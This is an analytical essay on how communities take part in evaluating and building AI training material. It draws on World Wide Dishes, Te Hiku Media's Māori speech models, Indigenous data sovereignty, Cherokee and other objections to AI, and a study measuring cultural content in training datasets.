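Researchers use World Wide Dishes, a dataset of food and the customs around it, to test what AI models know about regional cooking. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers made it. The dataset was meant to offer finer detail than existing ones, one of which assigns a single dish called "pottage" to eight African countries, though each has its own version with different ingredients.

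By the end of April 2024, after a month-long campaign, the dataset had 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages. Contributors chose the dishes, and community members helped decide what to record about them. In focus groups, they suggested details the organisers wouldn't have thought of, such as the time of day people eat a dish and the utensils they use.

"Community ambassadors" did most of the work, recruiting and helping people from their own regions. Posting on social media brought in few dishes, so they asked friends and relatives directly. They knew that many people at home had only slow 2G connections, so the organisers designed the website to work at that speed. Of the contributors, 62% used a phone. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, where network restrictions kept contributors off the site, an ambassador filled in the form for them.

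Oxford University's ethics board had approved the consent form, but many contributors could not understand it, even in translation, partly because of terms like "cookies". The organisers wrote a short version that linked to the full one. Contributors also preferred WhatsApp to mailing lists, so organisers ran groups from their personal accounts, which made it harder to keep their work separate from their private lives.

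There was little reliable information online about many of the dishes, so contributors rang their mothers and grandmothers to ask about recipes, utensils and mealtimes. An Egyptian ambassador photographed the meals her family made to break the Ramadan fast. A Nigerian ambassador noticed that the Hausa, one of the country's largest ethnic groups, were barely represented, and asked a Hausa acquaintance to spread the word.

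To keep the dataset usable, the organisers also removed duplicates and checked translations. They held regular office hours to explain copyright, because people kept uploading pictures from the internet that the project had no right to publish. They had to delete every picture whose licence they could not verify, and some valuable cultural knowledge was lost as a result. Contributors had uploaded only 71 of the 372 pictures left. Hall and colleagues want funders to pay for this kind of checking, which is slow and hard to expand.

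World Wide Dishes reaches partnership on the dataset's content. The ambassadors helped shape the form, ran their own WhatsApp groups and in several cases became organisers and co-authors. The community had less say over the dataset's purpose, which the first organisers had chosen before most people joined. It also had less say over the dataset's use, because the open licence lets anyone who follows its terms use the data without asking the contributors.

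### Who may speak for a community?

Each of these projects recruited participants differently, and each method left people out. Samiksha's question writers were between 19 and 36, all but one had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly. They could describe how hard it is to look after an elderly father who won't give up salty snacks, but the father himself might have asked a different question. The civil-society organisations knew more about poor and rural patients, but told the researchers that their own views could not replace those of users.

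World Wide Dishes recruited contributors largely through networks of AI researchers. Four people supplied all 85 of Algeria's dishes, and one person supplied all 33 from the Philippines. The organisers say they asked people what they ate themselves and did not try to decide which version of a dish was authentic or where it came from. *The World Wide recipe* (2024), a companion paper, likewise explains that the aim was to learn which dishes might be present in a place, not to establish the truth about them. The project is honest about this limit, but a developer who scored a model against the Philippine entries would still be treating one person's meals as representative of the national cuisine.

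Asking who taught whom, as the Hawaiian teachers do, is a stricter way to decide who has authority. It gives authority to people whose learning others can trace, so a confident stranger cannot just claim it. This works better for traditional stories and proverbs, which have recognised teachers, than for everyday habits like breakfast. It could also silence people who know a tradition well but learned it outside an approved line of teachers. Experts also disagree with one another. One teacher recalled being baffled to read in a Hawaiian-language newspaper that surfing was bad.

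People who agree that a community should be in charge may still disagree about who should act for it. In Zhao and colleagues' study, teachers in one workshop wanted state education officials to run an auditing tool, those in another wanted no government involvement, and those in a third preferred to leave it to each school.

Asking who can speak about a particular matter seems more sensible than asking who can speak for a whole community. A parent in Kerala can report what relatives say about caesareans, and a drum maker can say which strap is wrong, without a mandate from the community. But a decision about who may use a people's stories binds everyone in the community, so an institution that members accept needs to make it.

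### What a small group can show

Evaluations like these often rely on 8 to 40 volunteers, who can find problems but cannot measure how common they are. If the volunteers were a random sample and one community member in ten would notice a fault, the chance that at least one volunteer would notice it would be 57% with 8 people, 90% with 22 (1 − 0.9²²) and 99% with 40. A few dozen people should catch most faults that a tenth of the community would recognise, but they could easily miss one that only a small minority would see, such as the deafblind people for whom the red band on a cane matters.

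Estimating a rate takes far more people. Half of the 22 Hawaiian teachers had personally come across bias when using AI for education. Even if the sample were random, the share among all teachers could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The sample wasn't random, because the teachers came from two schools and chose to stay after work to talk about AI. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that teachers who avoid or oppose AI may have stayed away.

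Collecting more ratings from the same people doesn't solve this problem. Hamna and colleagues found that two AI judges scored differently from people. The odds of the difference arising by chance were less than one in 10¹⁰⁰, and they describe it as true of the population. But the human ratings came from only 23 evaluators. The result is overwhelming evidence that these 23 people scored differently from the AI judges, and much weaker evidence about Indian chatbot users in general, because a strict evaluator's hundredth rating adds little to the first fifty.

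This matters less when the task is to find faults. If one teacher can explain why a picture of a bamboo stamp is wrong, that is enough to show the fault, no matter how many colleagues have never seen a bamboo stamp.

### When is it exploitation?

Payment varied widely. The Hawaiian teachers each received a $40 gift card for an hour. Samiksha's workers earned 10 rupees (about 11 US cents) for writing or adapting a question and 20 rupees for an evaluation. Whether those rates are fair depends on how long each task took. The five civil-society organisations received nothing. The contributors to World Wide Dishes were also unpaid, as its organisers had no money for payments.

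Those organisers are unusually frank about their discomfort. Some ambassadors hesitated to ask friends and relatives to work for free. Most contributions came from Africa. Hall and colleagues suggest that this may reflect *ubuntu*, a philosophy of family and unity found in many African cultures, or that Africans had seen how badly AI represents them and felt an urgent need to correct it. Ambassadors had encouraged this feeling by showing people how poorly existing systems handled their food.

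Unpaid work is not exploitative in itself. People write encyclopedia articles and restore old railways without pay, and many contributors to World Wide Dishes shared its aim of making AI work for Africans. But it is hard to refuse to take part when the alternative is being left out, particularly for people whom others have left out for centuries, and companies that do not pay them may benefit from the result. Hall and colleagues conclude that organisers should promise less and explain clearly that better data will not undo discrimination.

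Paying contributors would help, but the usual payment systems can conflict with how people share cultural knowledge. Companies that employ data workers sometimes treat several people using one account as a sign of fraud, although many households have only one computer. On World Wide Dishes, a good entry often needed a daughter to type, a mother to remember the recipe and an aunt to send the photograph. A fair system would have to pay people for this joint work without penalising them for sharing an account.

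A person who takes part in a study once, for an hour and $40, loses little but has no chance to find out whether the researchers understood them. For a community that receives many such requests, the hours add up, and each new team may ask it to explain the same things again.

### Does anything change afterwards?

Community control over an evaluation and the power to act on its results don't always go together. OpenAI gave its experts no formal power over how IndQA is used, but the company can change its models and says it will use the benchmark to measure their progress. The volunteers behind World Wide Dishes had far more say over their dataset but have no power over any company's image generator.

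It is also difficult to tell whether an evaluation caused a change. Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI was developing Hindi voices. India is ChatGPT's second-largest market, which would be reason enough to develop them without any benchmark. A Hindi voice can still give culturally inappropriate advice. Better evidence would be a published record of the faults experts found, the changes the company made in response, and the results of a new test by the same experts.

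Samiksha could also have an effect without a model's maker improving it, because four of the five organisations run their own chatbots and could switch to a model that evaluators preferred. Similarly, the Hawaiian teachers showed little interest in changing AI companies' products and mainly wanted to decide whether a lesson plan was suitable or whether to use AI at all. An audit that persuades a school not to use a tool has succeeded, even if the tool stays the same. Findings can be acted on most directly in the test programme for Hawaiian-speaking pupils, because the people who approve the analysis also control the test.

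### The case for asking less

More power usually means more work, which complicates the implication of Arnstein's ladder that higher is better. Hamna and colleagues originally hoped that the civil-society organisations would write questions with ideal answers. The organisations were keen to help, but urgent health work left them no time for that or for detailed scoring. They could manage a few hour-long conversations spread over the project. Insisting on full partnership might have limited the researchers to organisations with staff to spare, which are probably not the ones closest to the poorest patients.

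Light consultation can also change a project more than its place on the ladder suggests. Zhao and colleagues had planned to build a general-purpose auditing tool for Hawai'i's teachers. After four hours of workshops, they concluded that the tool would harm the community by flattening local knowledge, and they dropped the plan.

Still, those teachers had to rely on the researchers' willingness to listen. Arnstein objected to consultation because nothing obliges officials to act on what they hear, and that objection holds even when researchers mean well. A community might reasonably choose only to be consulted, but it should be the one to choose, and it should be able to stop the project or demand more say later.

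A second short meeting would also make consultation safer. For their next evaluations, Hamna and colleagues plan to let civil-society organisations review the topics, questions and rubrics during the work, and to pay them. If the five organisations had spent an hour reviewing Samiksha's four criteria in 2025, they might have noticed that the criteria no longer included the user's family.

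## Should communities lead the making of training material?

Communities have a strong claim to lead the making of training material about themselves. The reason people give most often, that outsiders would do it badly, is not the most secure one. Training material is everything a model learns from, including texts, recordings, example answers and the instructions that raters follow. Supporters of community leadership make four arguments:

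- **Knowledge:** outsiders cannot tell good examples from bad.
- **Authority:** some material is not an outsider's to give.
- **Error:** faulty machine-made text in a small language becomes training material for the next model.
- **Benefit:** the people who supply the material should gain from the tool.

A project can satisfy one of these arguments without satisfying the others. A company that hired the best Māori linguists would satisfy the argument from knowledge but not the one from authority. A community that owned a useless model would have authority over it but would not benefit from it.

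### From a radio archive to a speech model

Te Hiku Media, in the far north of New Zealand, has dealt with all four problems. It began in 1990 as a Māori-language radio station, belongs to five Māori tribes (*iwi*), and now also develops software. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022) traces its technical work to a meeting in May 2013, where elders and other native speakers passed two resolutions that led the station into digital work. Its mission was to spread the Māori spoken in the tribes' homelands. About 84% of the tribes' members live outside those homelands, so an online archive could reach people a local transmitter could not.

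Staff had recorded elders and community meetings for decades. In 2017, after digitising thousands of hours of audio, they began transcribing interviews with elders and tagging phrases specific to the region. The work was so slow that they decided to automate it.

A speech-recognition model learns from recordings paired with correct transcripts. Te Hiku started with elders because it most wanted to transcribe their speech. The model also needed recordings of children, middle-aged people and second-language learners, as Te Hiku's chief technology officer, Keoni Mahelona, explains in NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. Te Hiku therefore ran a campaign called Kōrero Māori ("speak Māori"), in which volunteers read phrases aloud. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of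 labelled speech. Te Hiku credits its success in gathering data to the trust it had built with Māori communities, which a company new to the region would not have had.

Te Hiku used this material to build a transcription tool called Kaituhi and a synthetic Māori voice. It later added Rongo, an app that helps people practise pronunciation in private. According to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media Launch 'Rongo'*, the government awarded Te Hiku $13 million in 2019 for Papa Reo, a seven-year project to build language tools, starting with Māori. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* adds that Papa Reo should let smaller Indigenous communities build their own language tools.

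Developers usually measure transcription by its word error rate, which is the number of words that are wrong, missing or added, divided by the number of words spoken. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), writing from inside Te Hiku, report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that the model's word error rate on Te Hiku's own test recordings fell from 27% to 10% as the training audio grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours. Te Hiku also changed to a newer type of model during that time, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra audio alone.

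IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence* reports that a 2021 model was 92% accurate, which would normally mean an 8% error rate, lower than in the 2024 paper. The two figures probably come from different tests. In 2024 Scoop called Te Hiku's tools the best in the world, but a fair ranking would require every system to transcribe the same recordings.

### A lower error rate and a worse model

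The best evidence for the argument from knowledge is a model that Te Hiku held back. Leoni and colleagues report that an earlier version tended to drop text when a second person spoke in an interview. Language specialists compiled an hour of radio news with many speaker changes to test for the fault, and engineers created extra training examples by joining recordings of different people. The new model mostly solved the problem and had a lower word error rate.

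The specialists then read the transcripts. Native speakers in the Far North often pronounce *wh* as *h*, so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like *hakarongo*, but still write *wh*. Earlier versions had handled this correctly. The new one sometimes dropped the *w* and split the word, so that *whakamua* (forward) became *haka mua*, which is gibberish. It also confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that mark tense.

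Te Hiku was willing to release a model that confused *ko* and *kua*, because either word could be grammatical in the sentences concerned, but not one that garbled the dialect of the tribes Te Hiku serves.

The team suspected that the cause was 930 hours of English audio in the training set, because English spells the sound *h* with the letter *h*. The team added about 90 hours from Kōrero Māori, with speech from many regions, and more than 500 hours of synthetic material that switched between languages. The specialists were then satisfied, and the word error rate fell again.

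An error rate counts every word equally, so a model can improve on average while getting worse for one group of speakers. Only someone who knew the dialect would have seen that *haka mua* was more serious than an ordinary slip. A large company could also employ such people, but community control mattered because it let the specialists stop the release. A company that wanted to serve all Māori speakers might have heard the same objection and reasonably released the model with the lower average error rate.

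Outsiders have also built good tools for Māori. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a report from the University of Waikato, tested whether researchers could run useful language models on their own affordable hardware. Most of the small chatbots performed poorly. Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, but Llama 2, after fine-tuning on Māori material, described it as an agreement between the governments of India and Asia. In answer to another question, the model repeated the word *momo* until it ran out of space.

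For transcription, however, the largest version of OpenAI's Whisper did so well that the researchers saw no need to fine-tune it. In their summary, they report that Whisper was 96% accurate on Māori speech, but they describe no test behind the figure, so it doesn't show whether Whisper beats Te Hiku's model. Whisper's sample transcripts are still some evidence against the claim that only a community can make a competent tool.

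ChatGPT writes fluent Māori, but in the standard form taught in schools and used on national television, according to an IEEE Spectrum article that Telkom University (2026) reposted. Te Taka Keegan, a professor at Waikato, wanted a voice that spoke the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. 1News' *What is real?* (2025) describes regional differences such as *tupuna* or *tipuna* for "ancestor" and *tātou* or *tātau* for "all of us".

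Keegan and a master's student, Kingsley Eng, recorded the translator and teacher Ngaringi Katipa. They began with passages from books, then added sentences and rare words chosen by Keegan's brother, a Māori linguist. The final recordings totalled 7 hours and 45 minutes, though developers commonly recommend hundreds of hours. Giving the model pronunciation rules helped, because vowel length changes meaning in Māori. For example, *keke* means "cake" and *kēkē* means "armpit". The synthetic voice had a word error rate of 6.78%. When 68 fluent speakers, including some of Katipa's relatives, tried to tell Katipa's real voice from the synthetic one, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

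The argument that communities should lead because of what they know is strongest for dialects and for judging which faults matter. It is weaker for a standard language with plenty of text and audio, where a large amount of data can make up for a lot of missing knowledge.

### Whose permission?

Keegan concedes that the big companies' models work well. He objects that the companies took Māori text and recordings "with no input from us" and that Māori don't own the result. His objection is about who has authority over the material, so better models would not answer it.

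Data sovereignty is a people's right to govern how data about them is collected, used and shared. Te Hiku bases its case partly on Article 31 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. The article recognises Indigenous peoples' right to control their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including oral traditions, and the intellectual property in them.

The CARE principles for Indigenous data, from the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, turn this idea into four headings:

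- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should gain from the data.
- **Authority to control:** they should decide how others use it.
- **Responsibility:** those who work with the data owe the people an account of how it serves them.
- **Ethics:** the people's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage.

CARE complements an older set of principles for scientific data called FAIR (findable, accessible, interoperable, reusable). Researchers can use FAIR to make data easy to share, and CARE to consider whether they should share it and on whose terms.

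Te Hiku puts similar ideas into its Kaitiakitanga Licence, which covers every recording from the Kōrero Māori campaign. *Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship, and under the licence Te Hiku is the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. It manages data and tools according to Māori custom, respects the standing of the people the data came from, and returns any benefit to them. Te Hiku does not release Māori data openly, and it judges requests for access by Māori custom.

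Te Hiku argues against simply giving its data away, which many programmers would find odd because they take pride in sharing code and data freely. It says most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from open-source technology, so open release mainly helps those who already have computers and engineers. Simply giving its data away, it argues, would mean that "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally". Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, compares data to land, which Māori lost on a vast scale under colonisation.

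Te Hiku has built its models with software from Mozilla and NVIDIA, and it does not oppose technology companies in general. It objects to those that take charge of Indigenous languages without the people who speak them. In 2024 Jones complained that no proficient Māori speakers were involved in creating the global companies' tools. In September 2026 Mahelona was the guest on *Big Tech Colon-AI-lism* (2026), an episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. It covered the problems that arise when large companies bring their "solutions" to Indigenous languages, and research that centres the communities' own expertise, norms and goals. In June of that year, *Digital Colonisation 2.0* (Husband, 2026) had reported that other Māori experts feared a new form of colonisation unless stronger protections were put in place.

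The licence gives Te Hiku control over the recordings in its own archive, but it doesn't bind a company that collects Māori text from public websites, because that company never accepted it.

The problem of using public material is especially acute for New Zealand Sign Language. *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language* (Dalton-Reedy, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the board that promotes the language declared that "public visibility does not mean people have consented" to AI training. The board's statement covers people's image, movement and biometric data as well as their language. A developer can remove the author's name from a written sentence, but a sign language video shows the signer's face and body, and the face is part of the grammar.

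Someone also has to hold authority over the material. Katipa's recorded voice belongs to Katipa under ordinary intellectual property law, but Keegan says that from a Māori perspective it belongs to the collective, because it came down through Katipa's ancestors. Keegan has therefore not released the voice publicly and is discussing its guardianship with Katipa's three tribes.

That works for one voice with a known genealogy. A whole language is harder, since five tribes can decide about their own archive but can hardly forbid another tribe to share its stories, or a learner to publish a blog in Māori. The argument from authority is therefore much stronger for an elder's interview than for the rules of Māori spelling. (Secret and restricted knowledge is a case of its own, since some of it should not become data at all.)

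### Bad text that comes back

The argument from error concerns a feedback loop in training data. Someone uses machine translation to fill a website in a small language. A program that collects text from the web saves the pages and labels them as being in that language. A developer trains a model on them, and people use the model to write more pages.

The loop matters more for a small language because there is less good text to dilute the bad. If a language has ten million words of genuine text online, adding ten million machine-translated words would make half of the next model's training text in that language machine-translated. The same amount would be a negligible share of English text. Machine translations can easily enter training data through small-language editions of Wikipedia, since anyone can paste one into an article and developers often train on the encyclopedia. The Waikato researchers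 used Māori Wikipedia as a source.

The Māori section of C4, a large collection of web text that researchers have cleaned for training, was of poor quality, and much of it was not Māori. Google trained its mT5 model on the multilingual version of C4.

The researchers' work also shows how people with good intentions can add to the problem. They needed example questions and answers to turn a text predictor into a chatbot, but had no good set in Māori. So they translated about 30% of an English set with Google Translate, although a native speaker judged such translations poor. Several models trained partly on this material gave bad answers, which the researchers attributed mainly to poor or limited data. That is plausible, but the models had other limitations. For example, T5, trained on English, could not write long vowels, so it turned *tāngata* (people) into *tngata*.

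Filtering out machine translation might break the loop. The researchers trained a small model to separate authentic Māori from machine-translated Māori, and it was right about 98% of the time, though it tended to flag short sentences as translations. But the model could have scored well partly by recognizing differences in subject. The translated examples came from a set of chatbot instructions, and one of those in the report is about writing an algorithm, while the report's authentic example is a ceremonial greeting. A fairer test would use authentic and translated texts on the same subject.

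Te Hiku avoids the loop by having language specialists transcribe and review each recording before it enters a training or test set. But it also used hundreds of hours of synthetic speech to repair its model. The danger therefore comes from unchecked machine-made material, and the remedy is a competent reader with the time to check it and the power to reject it. A university or company could provide one, but communities are the obvious place to look because a small language may have few competent readers elsewhere.

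### Who gains from the tool?

The speakers of a language can benefit from a company's model even if the company never asked them. About 30% of New Zealanders can say more than a few words or phrases of Māori, but only 4.3% speak it fluently, so a chatbot that answers questions at any hour is useful to many learners. Inclusion therefore has value, but people who argue for it on these grounds should also count those it leaves worse off.

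Many Deaf people in New Zealand earn their living by teaching sign language, and Catherine Greenwood, who chairs the sign language board, asks what will happen to their income if an avatar starts teaching it. About 25,000 people in the country use the language, not all of them Deaf, so the market for lessons must be small. The board accepts that AI could improve access to information and services, but it wants Deaf people, including Deaf Māori, to help develop the technology. It also wants human experts to remain central in hospitals and courts, where a wrong sign could do serious harm.

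Corporate money and community ownership can coexist. Google offered Keegan an award he had not asked for, and he thought at first that the message might be a hoax (Te Ao Māori News, 2026). The company attached no conditions and claimed no stake, and the money allowed Keegan to pay Katipa fairly. A Wellington firm donated a year of web hosting and computing, but the tribes will need another way to pay for the computing when the year ends. Te Hiku faces a similar problem on a larger scale, since its seven-year Papa Reo grant dates from 2019 and should end in 2026.

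The question of who benefits is more individual for artists. *Beyond Bias*, a 2026 paper on a collaboration between the company Gooey.AI and the Goethe-Institut in India, proposes evaluating cultural AI through a process in which participants build datasets together, artists lead the fine-tuning of models, and those involved write the rules jointly. Part of the evaluation would be how much agency the participants have. The paper also discusses tensions over authorship, ownership and cultural extraction. A drawing usually has a known author, whom a developer can ask and pay. But a model fine-tuned on ten artists' work can produce a picture that none of them drew, so they need to agree beforehand who may sell it. Artists also cannot decide for everyone else, since a painter who uses a village's traditional patterns may own the painting but not the patterns.

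UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, has backed data commons in which a community sets the conditions for access to its linguistic and cultural data. The proposal came from a meeting UNESCO held with Microsoft and The GovLab, a governance research group, in New York in September 2026. The meeting's conclusions, published on 21 October, call for Indigenous peoples to have real decision-making power from the earliest stages of design, according to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026).

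A commons could let schools use recordings freely, charge companies for them and refuse their use in political campaigns. It would also give developers someone to ask. But UNESCO's proposal is not binding, and the programme that follows it will train and mentor only five or six Indigenous-led projects for six months. AIthropology Lab notes that a technology company, Microsoft, is taking part in the discussions alongside the communities that should be setting the terms. A community with no lawyer and no other offer may find it difficult to refuse what Microsoft suggests.

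### Some communities would rather not

A community that leads the making of training material may decide not to make any. On 6 June 2026, 91 people answered a survey about AI at a celebration in Kituwah, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians' mother town in North Carolina. They included elders, Cherokee speakers, other members of the tribe and learners. In *Should AI be used with the Cherokee language?*, Davin, Dornburg and Francis (2026) report that opposition to using generative AI in teaching Cherokee outweighed support four to one.

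The environmental impact of data centres was the most common concern in the written comments. Respondents also feared that AI would distort the language and that companies would train on whatever people typed in. One wrote that "it's rude to use AI when real, human speakers exist". One respondent, however, thought AI could help people with communication impairments and give learners more exposure to Cherokee. Another proposed a small model that the tribe would train itself and run on its own servers.

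The 91 respondents were at a cultural celebration, so they are not a random sample of the tribe and may care more about the language than members who stayed at home. The question was also about teaching, not training material. Even so, the choice of venue alone does not easily explain a four-to-one majority, and the concerns were similar across age groups and levels of experience with AI.

People at Six Nations of the Grand River, a Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) community in Ontario, were also wary. Six Nations Polytechnic's *Community Grounded Perspectives on AI in Indigenous Language Learning* describes a focus group open to the community and a 33-question survey of Indigenous staff and students. It reports themes but no numbers. Participants worried about the environment, about mistakes in languages with complex grammar, and about outsiders misusing their knowledge. They also doubted that AI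 suited the way they pass knowledge to later generations. But a tool might meet some of their practical needs, such as help with pronunciation and short phone lessons for people busy with family duties. The polytechnic concludes that such tools should at most supplement learning within the community.

In Mexico, the Ayuujk linguist Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil asks whether AI is necessary, given the water, energy and minerals it consumes, and says that communities must answer. AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026) sets out her view that states welcome storytelling apps in Indigenous languages but don't offer healthcare or justice in them. The activist Marco Martínez warns against believing that a language revives once a machine has learned it, because parents keep a language alive by speaking it to their children. In May 2026, fifteen digital activists who speak Tsotsil, Tseltal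 or Ch'ol met in Chiapas and discussed whether they wanted to engage with AI before discussing how.

These objections limit what community leadership can achieve. If a tribe owned its data and its model, that would settle the worry about companies profiting from the language. But neither ownership nor a better consent form would satisfy someone who objects to the electricity AI uses, or who thinks a grandmother should teach the language in person.

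### What leadership costs

Money is the most obvious objection. The Waikato report notes that Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 on 16,000 chips that cost $25,000 to $30,000 each. The chips alone therefore cost at least $400 million, far beyond the means of any tribe or most universities. A community can afford a dialect voice made from eight hours of recordings. For a general chatbot, it will probably have to adapt a model that a company has already trained on data the community did not choose.

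Community leadership also takes time, and AI companies carry on in the meantime. Keegan hopes eventually to build separate language models for Maniapoto, Tūhoe and other tribes, but children learning Māori this year will encounter ChatGPT's version of the language first. Where the last fluent speakers are old, they could die before a licence to protect their speech is agreed. In that case, it would make sense to record them now, with a promise that nobody will train on the recordings until the community has decided.

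Te Hiku itself acknowledges the risk of gatekeeping. It writes that Indigenous people often withhold knowledge to protect it from exploitation, but that this may also keep the knowledge from their own people and stop it passing to the next generation. If a licence permits only uses that benefit Māori, someone has to judge which uses qualify. That person could refuse a rival tribe, a critic or a young musician with unorthodox ideas. Publishing reasons for each refusal and allowing appeals would help, though both would add to the cost.

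Whoever makes the training material also decides which version of a culture the model learns. Te Hiku wanted its tools to sound like native speakers so that learners could imitate them. That choice is defensible, but it gives some people's Māori a higher status than others'. Separate dialect models would be fairer to each region, but they would divide a small supply of recordings, and a model trained on one woman's voice to represent Waikato-Maniapoto would learn her personal speech habits as the dialect. Outsiders' models also favour one version, the standard Māori of schools and television, and the outsiders chose it without asking anyone.

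The most serious objection is that a model will learn about a people whether or not they take part. The United Nations (2026) warns that AI systems trained on data that poorly represents Indigenous peoples may reduce thousands of communities to a few stereotypes. The Waikato researchers' sources of Māori text included the Bible, old newspapers and parliamentary debates. A model trained only on such texts would reproduce the Māori of church and parliament better than the Māori spoken at home. If a community withholds its own stories, a model may have only travel brochures and old ethnographies to learn from.

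This is a good reason for a community to consider sharing material, but it does little to justify a company taking that material without asking. The company could reduce the harm itself by paying for better sources or by making its model flag gaps in its information. Sharing data also doesn't guarantee that the model will portray the community better, because that depends on what training on cultural material changes.

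A community can also make its knowledge available without letting anyone train on it. In a method called retrieval, a model looks up passages in a chosen set of documents and answers from them. If the community holds the documents, it can correct or withdraw them later, which is very hard once a model has learned from them. The Waikato report recommends more work on this method, though in its own trials most of the small models answered questions about Māori documents badly, while one, Mistral NeMo, gave reasonable answers. The search step may have been part of the problem, because the software that matched questions to passages did not seem to have Māori in its vocabulary. The model would have to run on a computer that the community trusts, since a company that hosts the model receives every passage it looks up.

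## What does a model gain from training on cultural material?

Training on cultural material can improve a model's answers about a culture, but the gains are often small, and some models get worse. Material that members of a culture chose or rated seems to help more than material a program picked from a general collection.

### How much culture is in the data?

Developers seldom know how much of their training material relates to culture. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this for Cohere Labs, the research arm of an AI company. They had an AI model label 5.6 million examples from ten public datasets by subject, task and place. The model also labelled whether each example involved culture, either in one of the four senses that AlKhamissi and colleagues distinguish or more generally.

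| Dataset | What it contains | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Web text for pretraining | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instructions with example answers | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference data: answers that an AI model has rated | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning problems | 0.8% |
| Aya | Questions and answers from volunteers around the world | 68% |
| ShareLM | Conversations that people had with chatbots | 24% |

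The "funnel" is the drop in the share of cultural material from web text to the later stages of training. The drop isn't steady, because the share is larger in the preference data than in the instruction data, which developers normally use first. Mathematics accounts for the difference, as it makes up 42% of the labelled instruction examples and only 4% of the preference examples. Without it, the cultural share would be 18% or 19% in both. The reasoning data is 89% mathematics, which leaves little room for cultural material.

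The method probably exaggerates the first drop. The labelling model read whole web documents but only the prompts in the later datasets, and a long web page has more room for a cultural reference than a one-line question. The web sample also included up to 10,000 documents from each non-English language, so only about 12% of it was in English, unlike the mix a model would normally learn from.

The chatbot conversations are a better standard for judging whether 12% cultural content in the instruction data is too little. People brought culture into about a quarter of them. Only 3% of medical questions in the main datasets had cultural content, whereas the Indian workers who wrote Samiksha's health questions often mentioned what friends and relatives had told them.

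All these percentages depend on a broad definition of "cultural." It includes an arithmetic problem about the cost of a wedding in rupees and a request to translate a passage from Russian into Korean. People also found it hard to decide which prompts were cultural. When three native speakers labelled the same prompts, their agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.57 depending on the language, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

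How much of Aya counts as cultural depends heavily on the definition. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) manually removed general questions, such as how many hearts an octopus has, from Aya's Chinese, Japanese and Arabic examples, keeping 27% of the Chinese, 18% of the Japanese and 3% of the Arabic. Those are only three of Aya's many languages, so the overall figure of 68% could still be right under the broader definition. But a developer should not assume that two-thirds of Aya would teach a model much about anyone's culture.

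### More languages, more places

Sahu and colleagues also added the languages in each dataset one at a time, starting with English. The cultural share soon stopped rising, but the number of places kept growing.

How much of the material is cultural depends mainly on where it comes from. Translating an algebra problem into Thai does not make it cultural, but text that people originally wrote in another language tends to be about the places where they live. Of the Amharic cultural documents that the model could match to a place, 73% were about Ethiopia.

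Web text in a widely spoken language can still contain little from its smaller communities of speakers. Brazil accounts for 74% of the Portuguese documents and Portugal for 11%, while Mozambique is not among the top five places. This may help explain why models gave Mozambican characters Brazilian grammar, though those models may have been trained on other collections. Only one of the 50 most common places in the web sample's cultural content is in Africa.

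### Filtering or labelling

Sahu and colleagues tried two ways of using the labeled examples, both with Tiny Aya, a multilingual model that is small by current standards, with 3.35 billion parameters. The training data came from Dolci Instruct, with 50,000 of its English prompts translated into Tiny Aya's 66 other languages.

In one experiment, they fine-tuned a version of Tiny Aya that could already follow instructions on the cultural 15% of this data. In the other, they started from a version that had only been pretrained, and trained it on the full dataset, with and without labels. They added the labels to the prompts and also to the start of the answers, so that the model learned to write them itself. They randomly left out many of the labels so that the model would not depend on having them in the prompt.

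The table gives the change in percentage points on five tests:

| Test | What it measures | Fine-tuning on the cultural 15% | Labelling the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd | Judging etiquette in short stories | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| BLEnD | Facts about daily life | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| BBQ | Avoiding stereotyped answers | 0.0 | +6.0 |
| MGSM | School mathematics in 11 languages | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| Global MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | −1.6 | +2.3 |

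Fine-tuning on the cultural portion barely improved the model's etiquette score and lowered its mathematics score by five points, probably because it lost skills that the chosen examples didn't exercise. In Japanese, its mathematics score fell from 55% to 46%. The overall loss on BLEnD was small, but results varied by country. When the questions were in local languages, the scores for the United States and Nigeria each rose by 2.5 points, while the score for Greece fell from 42% to 35%.

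Labelling looks much better, but the eight-point gain comes from only one of the four ways the researchers ran NormAd. They asked the questions in English or in several languages, and had the model either answer immediately or reason step by step first.

| NormAd setting | Fine-tuning on the cultural 15% | Labelling the full dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Several languages, immediate answer | +0.2 | +8.0 |
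| English, immediate answer | +3.4 | +2.8 |
| Several languages, reasoning first | +0.4 | −3.9 |
| English, reasoning first | +1.2 | −3.7 |

Averaged over the four settings, fine-tuning gained 1.3 points and labelling 0.8, which reverses the headline result. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance. Labelling showed a clearer pattern, helping when the model answered immediately and hurting when it reasoned first. Perhaps writing a label such as "Korea" leads the model to consider Korean customs, and step-by-step reasoning makes the label unnecessary.

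It makes sense that labelling did not improve the model's knowledge of facts, since a label can help a model retrieve what it has learned but doesn't supply missing facts, such as what Ethiopian children eat. The labels also named the subject, the task and the place, so the cultural label may not have caused the gains.

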